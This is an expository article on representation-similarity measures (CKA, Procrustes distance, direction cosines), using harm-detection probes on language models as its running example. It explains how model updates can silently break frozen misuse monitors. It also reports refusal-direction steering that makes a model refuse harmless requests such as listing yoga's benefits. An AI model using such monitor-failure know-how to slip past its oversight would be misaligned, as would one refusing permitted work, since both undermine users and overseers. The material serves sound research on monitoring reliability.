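# When rotation-invariant similarity measures and concept directions disagree about neural representations

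## Activations, concept directions and changes of coordinates

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, one per layer, before it produces an output. Each list is an activation, and the way a network's activations encode its inputs is the network's representation of them. Researchers compare representations across networks of different sizes, networks trained from different random starting points, and versions of one network before and after further training. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys the many measures proposed for these comparisons.

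Centred kernel alignment (CKA) and Procrustes distance compare how the inputs are arranged relative to one another and ignore rotations of the whole arrangement. Cosines between directions, and principal angles between subspaces, compare particular directions in fixed coordinates. One kind of measure can indicate that two networks are similar while the other indicates that they are different. This matters in practice because developers now read and edit individual directions in working systems. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that its findings informed misuse detectors that Google runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. These detectors read activations that the model computes anyway, so they need far less computation than a second language model reading the same conversation.

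### From activations to a detector

For each of N inputs, a network computes D numbers at a given layer. Stacking these gives a matrix R with N rows, one per input, and D columns, which are the coordinates of activation space. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), D is 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B and 5,120 for two larger models.

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, most of these comparisons take place in the residual stream. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a starting vector. Every layer then reads the vector and adds something to it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write one layer as two additions:

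x̃ = x + Attn(x), then x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn is the attention step, which also draws on earlier tokens, and MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The residual stream is the running sum x. A request has many tokens and so many activations, and a researcher must choose which activations to keep. Tsatsos averages them over the last eight tokens of the request.

A simplified example has four requests and D = 2. The first coordinate roughly tracks harm, and the second tracks whether the request is phrased as a question. Two of the requests are harmless. One asks how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the other asks for a list of the benefits of yoga. Of the two harmful requests, one asks how to kill a person and the other asks for a defamatory article.

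| Request | Activation | Probe score | Activation after a quarter turn | Score from the old probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | (2, 3) | 2 | (−3, 2) | −3 |
| Benefits of yoga | (0, 1) | 0 | (−1, 0) | −1 |
| Kill a person | (4, 3) | 4 | (−3, 4) | −3 |
| Defamatory article | (6, 1) | 6 | (−1, 6) | −1 |

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w·x + b by multiplying each coordinate by a weight, adding up the products and adding an offset b. Fitting the probe means choosing w and b so that harmful requests score high, usually by logistic regression on labelled examples. Here w = (1, 0) and b = 0 are enough, and they give the scores in the third column. The score doesn't depend on the part of x perpendicular to w, so the phrasing of the request doesn't affect it. The probe also needs a threshold T to raise alarms. With T = 3, it flags both harmful requests and neither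 harmless one, so the monitor's operating point is a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%.

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random harmful request scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half. All four harmful–harmless pairs in the table are in the right order, so AUROC is 1. If the Python request had scored 5, it would have outranked the request about killing a person, one pair in four would have been wrong, and AUROC would have dropped to 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change it. It is therefore a good summary of what a probe could do at some threshold, but a poor guide to how the probe performs at the threshold actually chosen. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM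 Residual Streams* (2026) gives the same warning about behaviour at low false-positive rates.

A cruder way to get a direction for harm, which needs no fitting, is to subtract the mean of the harmless activations from the mean of the harmful ones. In the table the means are (5, 2) for harmful and (1, 2) for harmless, so the difference-of-means direction is (4, 0). Arditi and colleagues computed such vectors from 128 harmful and 128 harmless training instructions per model, at every layer and at several token positions, and then kept the one that worked best on separate validation examples. The length of a difference-of-means vector is also informative because it is the distance between the two means.

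The same vector can also be used as a steering vector. Adding it to the activations of a harmless request moves them towards the mean for harmful requests. When Arditi and colleagues added theirs at a single layer, across all token positions, chat models refused harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, a small Google model, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. A concept direction can therefore be used to read a concept from activations or to write it into them, and a direction that works well for one use need not work well for the other.

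Neither recipe yields a unique direction for harm. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the groups of examples, the token positions and the normalisation all help determine a steering vector. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature*, two difference-of-means directions from the same layer of the same model were nearly perpendicular. One was computed from the last token of each request, and the other from all the tokens, pooled by taking maxima. Removing the last-token direction left the pooled one essentially intact. A small cosine between two directions may therefore reflect how they were extracted rather than anything about the network.

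### What a measure ignores

Suppose two representations differ only in the numbering of their coordinates. Few people would call that a real difference, and a sensible measure should overlook it. Klabunde and colleagues make this exact. Let φ and φ′ be two transformations from some group, for instance two rotations. A measure m is invariant to the group if

m(R, R′) = m(φ(R), φ′(R′))

for every pair of representations and every choice of φ and φ′. The groups they list run from permutations of the coordinates, through rotations (reflections included), to all invertible linear maps. Uniform rescaling and translation (adding one constant vector to every activation) are groups as well, and affine maps combine translations with the invertible linear maps.

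A measure that is invariant to a group of transformations cannot distinguish representations that those transformations map onto each other. Some researchers have argued for invariance to every invertible linear map, because a following linear layer could undo any of them. Klabunde and colleagues report the objection that, with more dimensions than inputs, such a measure treats all full-rank representations as identical, because an invertible map can carry any N linearly independent points onto any other N. Invariance only to rotations is a compromise, because rotations preserve every distance and angle between inputs, and the measure can still compare these.

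In the formula, φ and φ′ can differ. The cosine between a concept direction in one network and a concept direction in the other stays the same if both networks' activations undergo the same rotation, but it can change if only one network's activations are rotated. CKA and Procrustes distance stay the same in both cases. Most of the conflicts between the two families of measures come from this difference. Whether rotating one network alone counts as a real change or only a change of coordinates depends on what the researcher wants to know.

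### Why the coordinates are arbitrary

For the network itself it is bookkeeping. Let x be an activation, written as a row, and W the weight matrix with which the next layer reads it, so that the layer receives xW. Now rotate the activation by a matrix Q, whose transpose Qᵀ undoes it (QQᵀ = I), and replace W by QᵀW. The layer receives

(xQ)(QᵀW) = x(QQᵀ)W = xW,

exactly what it received before. In the table, the quarter turn sends (a, b) to (−b, a). Say a unit in the next layer has weights (1, 1). From the original activations it receives 5, 1, 7 and 7. Turn its weights by the same quarter turn, to (−1, 1), and from the rotated activations it again receives 5, 1, 7 and 7.

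The proof for a transformer takes a little more care because all layers add to one stream. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024), a paper on shrinking language models, proves the result by following the rotation through the network. If we multiply the table of starting vectors by Q, the stream begins as xQ. We put Qᵀ in front of every matrix that reads the stream, which cancels the rotation before the layer's nonlinear step, so that step need not commute with rotations. We put Q after every matrix that writes to the stream, so the layer adds zQ instead of z. The sum is xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q, which is the old stream rotated by Q. The last matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, undoes the rotation, so the output is unchanged. Because the layers share one sum, they must all use the same Q. *ARO* (2026), a paper on training methods, also stresses this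 coupling across the network.

RMSNorm, a common way to normalise activations between layers, divides each activation by its length (up to a constant). Any learned scale for each coordinate can first be moved into the neighbouring weights. Rotations preserve length, so rotating an activation before RMSNorm then gives the same result as rotating it afterwards. LayerNorm, an older method, also subtracts the average of an activation's coordinates, which singles out the direction with all coordinates equal. Ashkboos and colleagues move this subtraction into the adjacent matrices, after which the proof applies.

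Experiments support the algebra. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, multiplied a random rotation into every matrix of a model with a rotation-compatible normalisation. The model's test loss was about 3.02 nats, and the rotation changed it by less than a change of random seed does. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms to about 14 decimal places that a compensated rotation cancels, and shows that the function does change without the compensation.

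The network's own weights have compensated for the rotation, but the weights of a frozen probe, one fitted earlier and applied unchanged, have not. As the last column of the table shows, the old probe scores the rotated activations at −3, −1, −3 and −1. Its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level, and at T = 3 it never raises an alarm. The network behaves exactly as before, and CKA between the old and new activations is 1. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, state the general remedy, which is to change the probe along with the coordinates so that it gives every input its old score. Here the changed probe is w = (0, 1), which recovers the scores 2, 0, 4 and 6.

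Lee and Kondor also prove a converse for the final layer. If two models give identical output scores, their last activations are related by an invertible linear map, provided that the activations span the space and the output matrix has full rank. This map can stretch the activations as well as rotate them. Murphy and Brostow (2026) point out in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* that under stretching, a vector used to read activations transforms differently from a vector added to them, and only the product of the two keeps its value. Under a pure rotation, both vectors transform in the same way, which is one reason rotations are easier to reason about.

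Training can make some axes special even though the network could compute the same function in any rotated coordinates. Elhage and colleagues investigated why a few coordinates of the residual stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other, which should not happen if no axis is special. They ruled out normalisation as the cause and found strong evidence against rounding error. They provisionally attribute the effect to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately.

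### Which networks share coordinates

How much a cosine between directions can mean depends on where the two directions come from.

Two models trained independently from different random starting weights don't share a coordinate system, so coordinate 17 of one has nothing to do with coordinate 17 of the other. A raw cosine between their harm directions is therefore close to meaningless, even if both models handle harmful requests identically. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, describes such models as computing the same function in "mutually unintelligible interior coordinates". To compare them, one has to either use a measure that ignores rotations or estimate the rotation and undo it before comparing directions.

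A successor model starts from the earlier model's weights and so from its coordinates. Further training may move the activations, but the shared starting point makes the angle between the old and new harm directions meaningful. A frozen probe also has some chance of working in this setting. Tsatsos compares four base models with two successors each: the developer's chat version and a version trained on reasoning texts that a stronger model wrote. Tsatsos divides both models' activations by the base model's standard deviation in each coordinate, because scaling each model by its own would put the two directions in slightly different coordinate systems.

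Within a single model, directions from two datasets at the same layer lie in the same space. Directions from two layers also share coordinates, since both layers read from and write to the same running sum, although the model may use a given direction differently in early and late layers. CKA and Procrustes distance, by contrast, compare rows input by input, so they can compare two layers on the same requests but not two datasets made up of different requests.

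### An unchanged score and a changed alarm rate

Shire and Kim (2026) describe the practical form of the problem in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. Someone deploys a probe for harmful requests, sets the threshold so that it flags 1% of harmless ones, and freezes both. Later, a new release replaces the model. If the scores of harmless requests have moved, the false-positive rate is no longer 1%, though the owner still believes it is. Shire and Kim say the monitor has failed closed if the rate has at least doubled, because it now stops requests it used to pass, and failed open if the rate has fallen by at least half.

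Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow bell curves of equal width, with means two standard deviations apart. AUROC is then 0.92, and a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests catches 37% of harmful ones. Now suppose the update adds one constant vector to every activation, which raises every score by one standard deviation. With the same threshold, the monitor flags 9.2% of harmless requests, nine times as many as its owner intended, and 75% of harmful ones. AUROC is still 0.92 because the order of the scores is the same. CKA stays at 1 because it subtracts the mean activation before comparing activations, and it does not use the probe or the threshold. The difference-of-means direction is also unchanged, with a cosine of 1 to the old direction, because the shift cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other.

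The quarter turn and the constant shift both leave CKA at 1. The quarter turn makes the harm direction perpendicular to the old one, so the frozen probe is useless. The direction doesn't change under the constant shift, and the probe ranks requests as well as before, but it raises nine times as many false alarms. Which of these measures, if any, should a monitor's owner check before trusting the monitor on a new model?

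## CKA and Procrustes distance

CKA and Procrustes distance compare how two networks represent the same inputs, even if the networks' coordinates are unrelated. CKA measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares the two sets of similarities without matching coordinates. Procrustes distance rotates one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining mismatch. Finding this rotation is a classical problem in statistics. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) later introduced CKA for neural networks, and its linear version soon became the usual choice.

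### Linear CKA

A hypothetical second network rotates the activations for the same four requests by 90 degrees and also discards all information about phrasing. Its first coordinate is then −2 for every request.

| Request | First network | Centred | Second network | Centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a Python process | (2, 3) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, −1) |
| Benefits of yoga | (0, 1) | (−3, −1) | (−2, 0) | (0, −3) |
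| Kill a person | (4, 3) | (1, 1) | (−2, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Defamatory article | (6, 1) | (3, −1) | (−2, 6) | (0, 3) |

Centring means subtracting each network's mean activation, here (3, 2) and (−2, 3). Call the centred matrices X and Y, with one row per request. Next, form K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each entry of K is the dot product of two requests' centred activations. It is positive when the network places both requests on the same side of the average and negative when it places them on opposite sides. For yoga and the defamatory article, the entry is (−3)(3) + (−1)(−1) = −8 in K and −9 in L. Finally, multiply the matrices entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by a factor that removes the overall size of each matrix:

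CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩), where ⟨K, L⟩ = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ

Here ⟨K, L⟩ = 400, ⟨K, K⟩ = 416 and ⟨L, L⟩ = 400, so CKA is 400/√(416 × 400), or about 0.98. This is the cosine between K and L if we read each matrix as one long list of numbers.

Rotating X by Q doesn't change the score, because (XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. Centring removes any constant shift, and the division removes any uniform rescaling. The networks can also have different widths, since K and L have one row and one column per input. But a score of 0.98 is uncomfortably high for this pair, because nobody could tell a question from a command using the second network's activations.

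### The orthogonal Procrustes problem

Procrustes distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations Q, where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Expanding the square gives

‖X − YQ‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 trace(QᵀYᵀX),

and only the last term depends on Q. The singular value decomposition factors YᵀX into USVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and S is diagonal with non-negative entries s₁, s₂ and so on, the singular values. The trace is largest when Q = UVᵀ, and it then equals the sum of the singular values. So the solution needs no search:

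d² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2(s₁ + s₂ + …)

In the example, the only non-zero entry of YᵀX is 20, so its singular values are 20 and 0, and d² = 24 + 20 − 40 = 4. This equals the squared length of the first network's phrasing column (1, −1, 1, −1), which no rotation can recover from the second network.

The Procrustes calculation also produces Q, which maps between the models. Since X ≈ YQ, a probe w for the first network becomes Qw for the second. The harm probe (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), the same probe that restored the old scores after the quarter turn. Researchers also use such maps to transfer steering vectors between models. CKA gives only a score, which doesn't show which direction in one network corresponds to which in the other.

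The data may not fully determine the map Q. In the example, the second network doesn't vary along its first coordinate, so the data leave the sign of one column of Q undetermined. In practice, much more of Q can be undetermined. With 1,000 requests and 4,096 dimensions, the centred activations span at most 999 dimensions, so the data don't determine how Q should map the remaining dimensions, of which there are at least 3,097.

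Raw Procrustes distance depends on the scale of the activations, so researchers often divide X by ‖X‖ and Y by ‖Y‖ first. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2, and in the example it is 0.17.

Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, placed Procrustes distance in a family of "shape metrics" that each minimise a mismatch over a set of allowed alignments. The strictest allows only reordering of the coordinates, while Procrustes distance allows any rotation. Partly equalising the variance in all directions before rotating gives other metrics in the family, and fully equalising it makes the distance invariant to every invertible linear map. An angular version uses the angle whose cosine is the sum of the singular values after rescaling.

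All of these distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus that from B to C, but one minus CKA does not. If two successive updates each leave CKA at 0.95 relative to the previous version, adding the two losses of 0.05 would give a minimum CKA of 0.90 between the first and third versions, but it can be as low as 0.805. Adding angles gives the correct minimum, because a CKA of 0.95 corresponds to 18.2 degrees, twice that is 36.4 degrees, and the cosine of 36.4 degrees is 0.805. Anyone tracking a model through a series of releases should therefore convert CKA to an angle before adding the changes.

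### Why high-variance directions dominate CKA

In the first network, harm accounts for five sixths of the variance and phrasing for one sixth. Both measures depend heavily on which of the two the second network loses.

| What the second network loses | CKA | Squared Procrustes distance after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it only rotates) | 1 | 0 |
| Phrasing | 0.98 | 0.17 |
| Harm | 0.20 | 1.18 |

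*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) explains the difference between the measures using two networks that vary along the same axes and differ only in how much they vary along each. Squared Procrustes distance is then the sum of the squared differences between their singular values. CKA multiplies *squared* singular values, so it depends on their fourth powers. In the example, harm has five times the variance of phrasing but contributes 25 times as much to ⟨K, K⟩ (400 versus 16).

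The gap widens for concepts that carry less variance. If a concept carries 1% of the variance in a network and the other 99% lies along one axis, erasing the concept lowers CKA from 1 to 0.99995 and raises the squared Procrustes distance from 0 to 0.01. Procrustes distance is much more sensitive, but a change of 0.01 on a scale that runs to 2 would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary effects of an update.

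Variances in real transformers can be far more uneven than this. If the few residual stream coordinates with outsized values also have 20 times the standard deviation of the others across inputs, each has 400 times the variance of an ordinary coordinate and 160,000 times the weight in ⟨K, K⟩.

### CKA as an average over probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) connects CKA to probes by deriving it from linear readouts. Let z be a target that lists the number we want to read out for each of the N inputs. For each network, we choose the readout weights that best align the output with z, subject to a penalty on the size of the weights. The first network's optimal weights are proportional to Xᵀz, so its outputs are proportional to XXᵀz = Kz. The second network's outputs are likewise proportional to Lz. The agreement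 between the two readouts is their dot product, zᵀKLz.

If we average the agreement over many targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the result is proportional to ⟨K, L⟩. Dividing by the size of each network's own readouts then gives exactly CKA.

If z is +1 for harmful requests and −1 for equally many harmless ones, the readout Xᵀz is the difference-of-means direction multiplied by N/2. In the example, z = (−1, −1, 1, 1) gives (8, 0), twice the direction (4, 0) computed earlier. A CKA score therefore measures how well difference-of-means readouts agree across the two networks, averaged over random labellings of the inputs. Each network has its own fitted readout, so a high score does not guarantee that a frozen probe from one network will work on the other.

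The average can hide the loss of one concept. When both networks represent harm and phrasing, the harm target contributes 400 to the total and the phrasing target contributes 16. After the second network loses phrasing, its readout for phrasing is zero on every request, but the total only falls from 416 to 400. A language model represents many concepts, and a monitor usually depends on one. If that concept is weakly represented, it can disappear with little effect on the average.

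Harvey and colleagues also consider the worst target instead of the average one. The lowest possible agreement is the smallest eigenvalue of ½(KL + LK). This value is of limited use for detecting disagreement because it is never above zero, even for two identical networks, since a target with the same value for every input can't be decoded after centring. Fixing z in advance makes more sense. Harvey and colleagues suggest this for comparisons with a specific hypothesis, and the owner of a harm monitor has one. Measuring agreement on the harm labels requires a labelled dataset, but agreement on other targets can't mask a disagreement on those labels.

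Procrustes distance puts limits on how far the readouts can differ. Write P for the Procrustes distance after rescaling and E for the average squared difference between the two networks' readouts. Then

P⁴/R ≤ E ≤ (4P² − P⁴)/R,

where R measures over how many dimensions the difference between the rescaled K and L is spread, and is at least 2. A small Procrustes distance therefore guarantees that readouts differ little on average. The reverse holds only when R is small. With E = 0.01 and R = 2, P² is at most 0.14. With the same E and R = 100, P² is at least 0.27, because many small differences add up in Procrustes distance while each random target picks up little of them. So Procrustes distance is the stricter test, although what it guarantees is still an average.

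### Deleting components from BERT

Ding and colleagues tested whether the measures respond to changes that matter. They took BERT, an early transformer language model with 768 coordinates per layer, and trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. They then deleted the activations' principal components, which are directions ranked by variance, starting with the smallest. They counted the deletion as detectable by a measure once the measured distance between the original and altered activations exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random starting points.

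The probe began at 80% accuracy, where chance was 50%. For the last layer, CKA passed the threshold only after 97% of the components were removed, and by then accuracy had dropped to 63%. Procrustes distance passed it after about 85% were removed, with accuracy at 70%. A third measure, projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (CCA), passed it after about 55% were removed, with accuracy at 75%. CCA-based measures are unchanged by invertible linear maps, so they give small components much more weight.

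Because of that sensitivity, projection-weighted CCA placed the seventh layers of two BERT models with different initializations further apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA handled this comparison well, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than to layers 4 or 10. Procrustes distance performed between these two measures and could distinguish layers once they were four or five apart.

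Ding and colleagues then ranked collections of models by each measure and by behaviour, and calculated how well the rankings agreed (1 is perfect, 0 is no relation). When they deleted components, the agreement with probe accuracy was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes distance and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. When they varied the layer, CKA scored highest on both language tasks (0.88 and 0.91), followed closely by Procrustes distance (0.86 and 0.89). On two harder tests of accuracy on unusual sentences, no measure reached 0.25. Procrustes distance was seldom the best measure but always close to it, and this consistency is the main reason to prefer it as a single measure.

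### Moving some of the points

In the BERT test, CKA failed to detect a loss. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the opposite error, in which CKA was low although little of importance had changed.

Adding one constant vector to every activation leaves CKA at 1. Adding it to only some of them is another matter. Split the inputs into two groups and slide one group away from the other in any direction. Davari and colleagues proved that, as the displacement grows, CKA between the old and new activations approaches

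(ρ / (1 − ρ)) × (‖m‖² / mean of ‖x‖²) × √d.

Here ρ is the smaller group's share of the inputs, m is the mean of that group's original centred activations, x runs over all the original centred activations, and d is their effective number of dimensions. If the smaller group is a single outlier among 10,000 inputs, the first factor is about 0.0001, and this outlier can bring CKA close to zero.

The first experiment used 10,000 points from each of two cubes in 1,000 dimensions. As one cube was moved away from the other, CKA soon dropped below 0.2, even though the points within each cube kept their positions relative to one another and the cubes stayed separate. The next experiment used activations for 10,000 images from the last hidden layer of an image classifier. Moving a subset of these activations in a direction that crossed no boundary between classes reduced CKA almost to 0, while a single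 linear classifier still sorted both the old and the new activations with over 90% accuracy. Moving the activation for a single image could have the same effect, but only if it moved thousands of units.

Something similar could happen in a monitored language model. If an update pushed harmful requests further from harmless ones along the probe's direction, the frozen probe would separate them better, but CKA could fall sharply. A large enough displacement would also increase Procrustes distance, because nearly all the variance of the new activations would lie along one axis, and no rotation can match that to activations spread over many axes.

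Davari and colleagues also trained a network to produce whatever CKA scores they chose between its own layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original network's. They could make the first and last layers look alike, or make all layers look different, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to about 85.4%. They also made the grid of scores form a picture of a Christmas tree. The network did this partly by moving a subset of one class away from the other points, as the theorem would suggest. Few developers would do this by accident, and Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may never arise in many applications. They worry about models whose training outsiders cannot inspect, such as downloaded ones, for which a reassuring CKA score is weak evidence.

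No measure was consistently best across the later tests that Klabunde and colleagues review. In one, researchers deleted neurons from image networks, and Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the resulting changes in behaviour better than CCA measures did. In another, CKA did worse than a measure based on the topology of the activations. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compares CKA with a more direct test, in which the early layers of one network feed the later layers of another through a fitted connection. The two methods could give considerably different results. A CKA value also has no intuitive meaning, as the paper notes, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of the representation is preserved.

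### Similar scores, different damage

Tonmoy (2026), in *Geometric Drift Metrics are Insufficient*, asked whether CKA can predict how much damage further training does to E5, a model that turns texts into vectors for search. E5 was originally trained with a contrastive objective, which taught it to place a query near the passages that answer it. Tonmoy trained some copies further with the same kind of objective and others to guess masked words, and added random noise to the weights of another copy. The table gives CKA with the original model and the change in search quality on a 100-point scale.

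| Change to E5 | CKA | Web search | Medical search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training, few weights | 0.884 | −2.1 | −1.4 |
| Random noise | 0.880 | −1.3 | −6.6 |
| Contrastive training, all weights | 0.854 | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Masked words, Wikipedia | 0.820 | −9.7 | −11.8 |
| Masked words, web search passages | 0.807 | −10.2 | −12.7 |

The abstract reports that, at a fixed CKA of about 0.83, contrastive training preserves search quality and masked-word training on the same passages lowers it by 10 points. The two CKA scores are actually 0.884 and 0.807, and the more damaged model has the lower one. For web search, CKA ranks the five models in nearly the right order of damage. But it is a very poor measure of how much damage there is, since a fall from 0.884 to 0.854 goes with less than one extra point of loss and a further fall to 0.820 with about seven.

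The medical results are better evidence for Tonmoy's thesis, because the model with the higher CKA performed worse. Random noise left CKA at 0.880 and reduced performance by 6.6 points, while contrastive training of all the weights lowered CKA to 0.854 but reduced performance by only 1.6 points.

The scores also depend on the input texts, which account for part of the apparent match. When medical passages replaced web search texts, CKA fell from 0.807 to 0.738 for the worst model and rose from 0.884 to 0.908 for the best.

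An experiment with BERT supports the same conclusion, although Tonmoy reports a different measure for it, the share of each text's ten nearest neighbours that stay the same. Masked-word training preserved 84% of neighbours and improved medical search by 1.2 points, while contrastive training preserved only 32% and improved search by 16 points. BERT was originally trained on masked words, so further training on them changed little, whereas learning to search required a large reorganisation. Geometry alone therefore does not show whether a large change is an improvement or damage.

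Tonmoy also found a problem for any study that judges similarity measures by probe accuracy. On the same E5 vectors, a probe that sorts banking questions by topic scored 63.5% with 2,000 training examples and a fixed penalty on its weights, and 92% with 10,000 examples and a tuned penalty. As contrastive training progressed, the weaker probe's accuracy rose by nearly 15 points while the stronger probe's stayed level. A poorly fitted probe can make a representation seem to gain information it already contained.

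### Too few inputs

Ordinary CKA is too high when there are more dimensions than inputs. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each input is similar only to itself. K and L then both have large diagonal entries and small off-diagonal ones, and they match well even if the networks have nothing in common.

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximate formula for the CKA score of unrelated random data. When both networks have D dimensions and the score is computed from N inputs, the formula simplifies to D/(D + N + 1). With 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama-3.1-8B, chance level is about 0.98 for 100 inputs, 0.80 for 1,000 and 0.29 for 10,000. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, which should lower these figures, but a CKA of 0.8 from 1,000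 inputs is not impressive in itself.

Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with recordings of people's brain activity. Ordinary CKA was high even after they shuffled the recordings so that the recordings no longer matched the images. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports the same kind of failure for language models, where ordinary CKA rose when the researchers added noise to the activations or broke the pairing between inputs.

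The usual correction, debiased CKA, removes the diagonals. Write K̃ and L̃ for K and L with zeros on the diagonal and **1** for a column of N ones. Debiased CKA then replaces ⟨K, L⟩ by

[ trace(K̃L̃) + (**1**ᵀK̃**1**)(**1**ᵀL̃**1**) / ((N − 1)(N − 2)) − 2(**1**ᵀK̃L̃**1**) / (N − 2) ] / (N(N − 3)),

and does the same for ⟨K, K⟩ and ⟨L, L⟩. The extra terms correct for having estimated the mean from the same inputs. The result can be anywhere from −1 to 1, and unrelated data score about 0. In the example with four requests, the correction lowers CKA only from 0.98 to 0.97. For the shuffled brain recordings of Murphy and colleagues, it brought the score down to zero.

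Measuring only some of the neurons has the opposite effect. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that even debiased CKA is then too low. If two systems represent the inputs identically in 300 equally important dimensions, and a researcher records 200 neurons from each, the paper's formula gives an expected score of about 0.40 instead of 1. The paper also derives a correction, which matters most for brains because anyone with access to a language model's activations can read every coordinate of a layer.

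Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no correction can entirely remove the bias in CKA or squared Procrustes distance when inputs and neurons are samples from larger populations. They construct cases that depend on a proportion p, in which the true CKA is p/√(2p² − 2p + 1). The average result of any estimator on a finite sample is a polynomial in p. The true CKA isn't a polynomial, so the two can't agree throughout any range of p. The same argument applies to squared Procrustes distance, whose true value is 2 − 2√p.

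The centred kernel distance avoids the problem by leaving out the division. Its square is ⟨K, K⟩ + ⟨L, L⟩ − 2⟨K, L⟩, with suitable averaging over inputs and neurons. Before averaging, the example gives 416 + 400 − 800 = 16, all due to the lost phrasing. The squared distance has an unbiased estimator, and the bound on its variance shrinks as the numbers of sampled inputs and neurons grow, however complex the inputs are. Sampling about as many inputs as neurons is most efficient.

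Xiong and colleagues don't claim that their distance is better in general, and they list its sensitivity to scale as a possible drawback. For a monitor, that sensitivity may be an advantage. If an update doubled every activation, CKA would stay at 1, but a frozen probe's scores would change, and so could its alarm rate at a fixed threshold. The centred kernel distance would change too, but like CKA, it would be unaffected by a constant shift.

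### What these measures are good for

CKA improved on measures that are invariant to all invertible linear maps because it could match corresponding layers of networks with the same architecture but different random initializations. The rankings by Ding and colleagues confirm that CKA works well for this kind of comparison, where the differences are broad and affect the main directions of variation. It is also stable with enough data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) resampled sets of 10,000 images 500 times and found that linear CKA values varied little for every pair of vision models.

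CKA and Procrustes distance need no labels, and they sometimes detect differences that ordinary test scores miss. Ding and colleagues compared 100 copies of BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies did about equally well on familiar sentences, but their accuracy on sentences designed to defeat shortcuts ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. With activations from familiar sentences only, a copy's distance from the best copy had a rank correlation with its loss of accuracy of 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.46 for CKA. Both measures were therefore informative about performance on the difficult sentences, though far from precise.

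Tonmoy concludes that these measures are good at detecting that a representation has changed, and that among updates with the same kind of training objective, larger changes tend to have larger effects. A fall in debiased CKA or a rise in Procrustes distance after an update is a good reason to use labelled examples to find out what changed. Tonmoy recommends keeping such examples from the task, or at least a record of the objective behind each update, because the score alone doesn't show whether the change did harm.

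## Cosine similarity between concept directions

CKA and Procrustes distance compare the whole arrangement of inputs, but a monitor usually reads a single direction. The usual way to compare two directions u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. The meaning of a value such as 0.3 depends on how the researcher obtained the vectors and on the coordinates used.

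### Chance level

Two random directions in D dimensions have a cosine of 0 on average. The standard deviation is 1/√D because the squared cosines between a vector and D perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages 1/D. In 4,096 dimensions the standard deviation is about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above chance.

This baseline is too low for directions computed from real activations. Activations vary much more along some axes than others, and the difference between two group means tends to lie along the high-variance axes whatever the groups are. Shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction gives a better baseline. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) did this in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, where they mapped difference-of-means directions from one language model into another and compared them with the second model's own directions.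 The 95th percentile of the shuffled cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66, depending on the models and the concept, so in the worst case a cosine of 0.6 would have been within the range expected by chance.

### Reading a concept and moving activations

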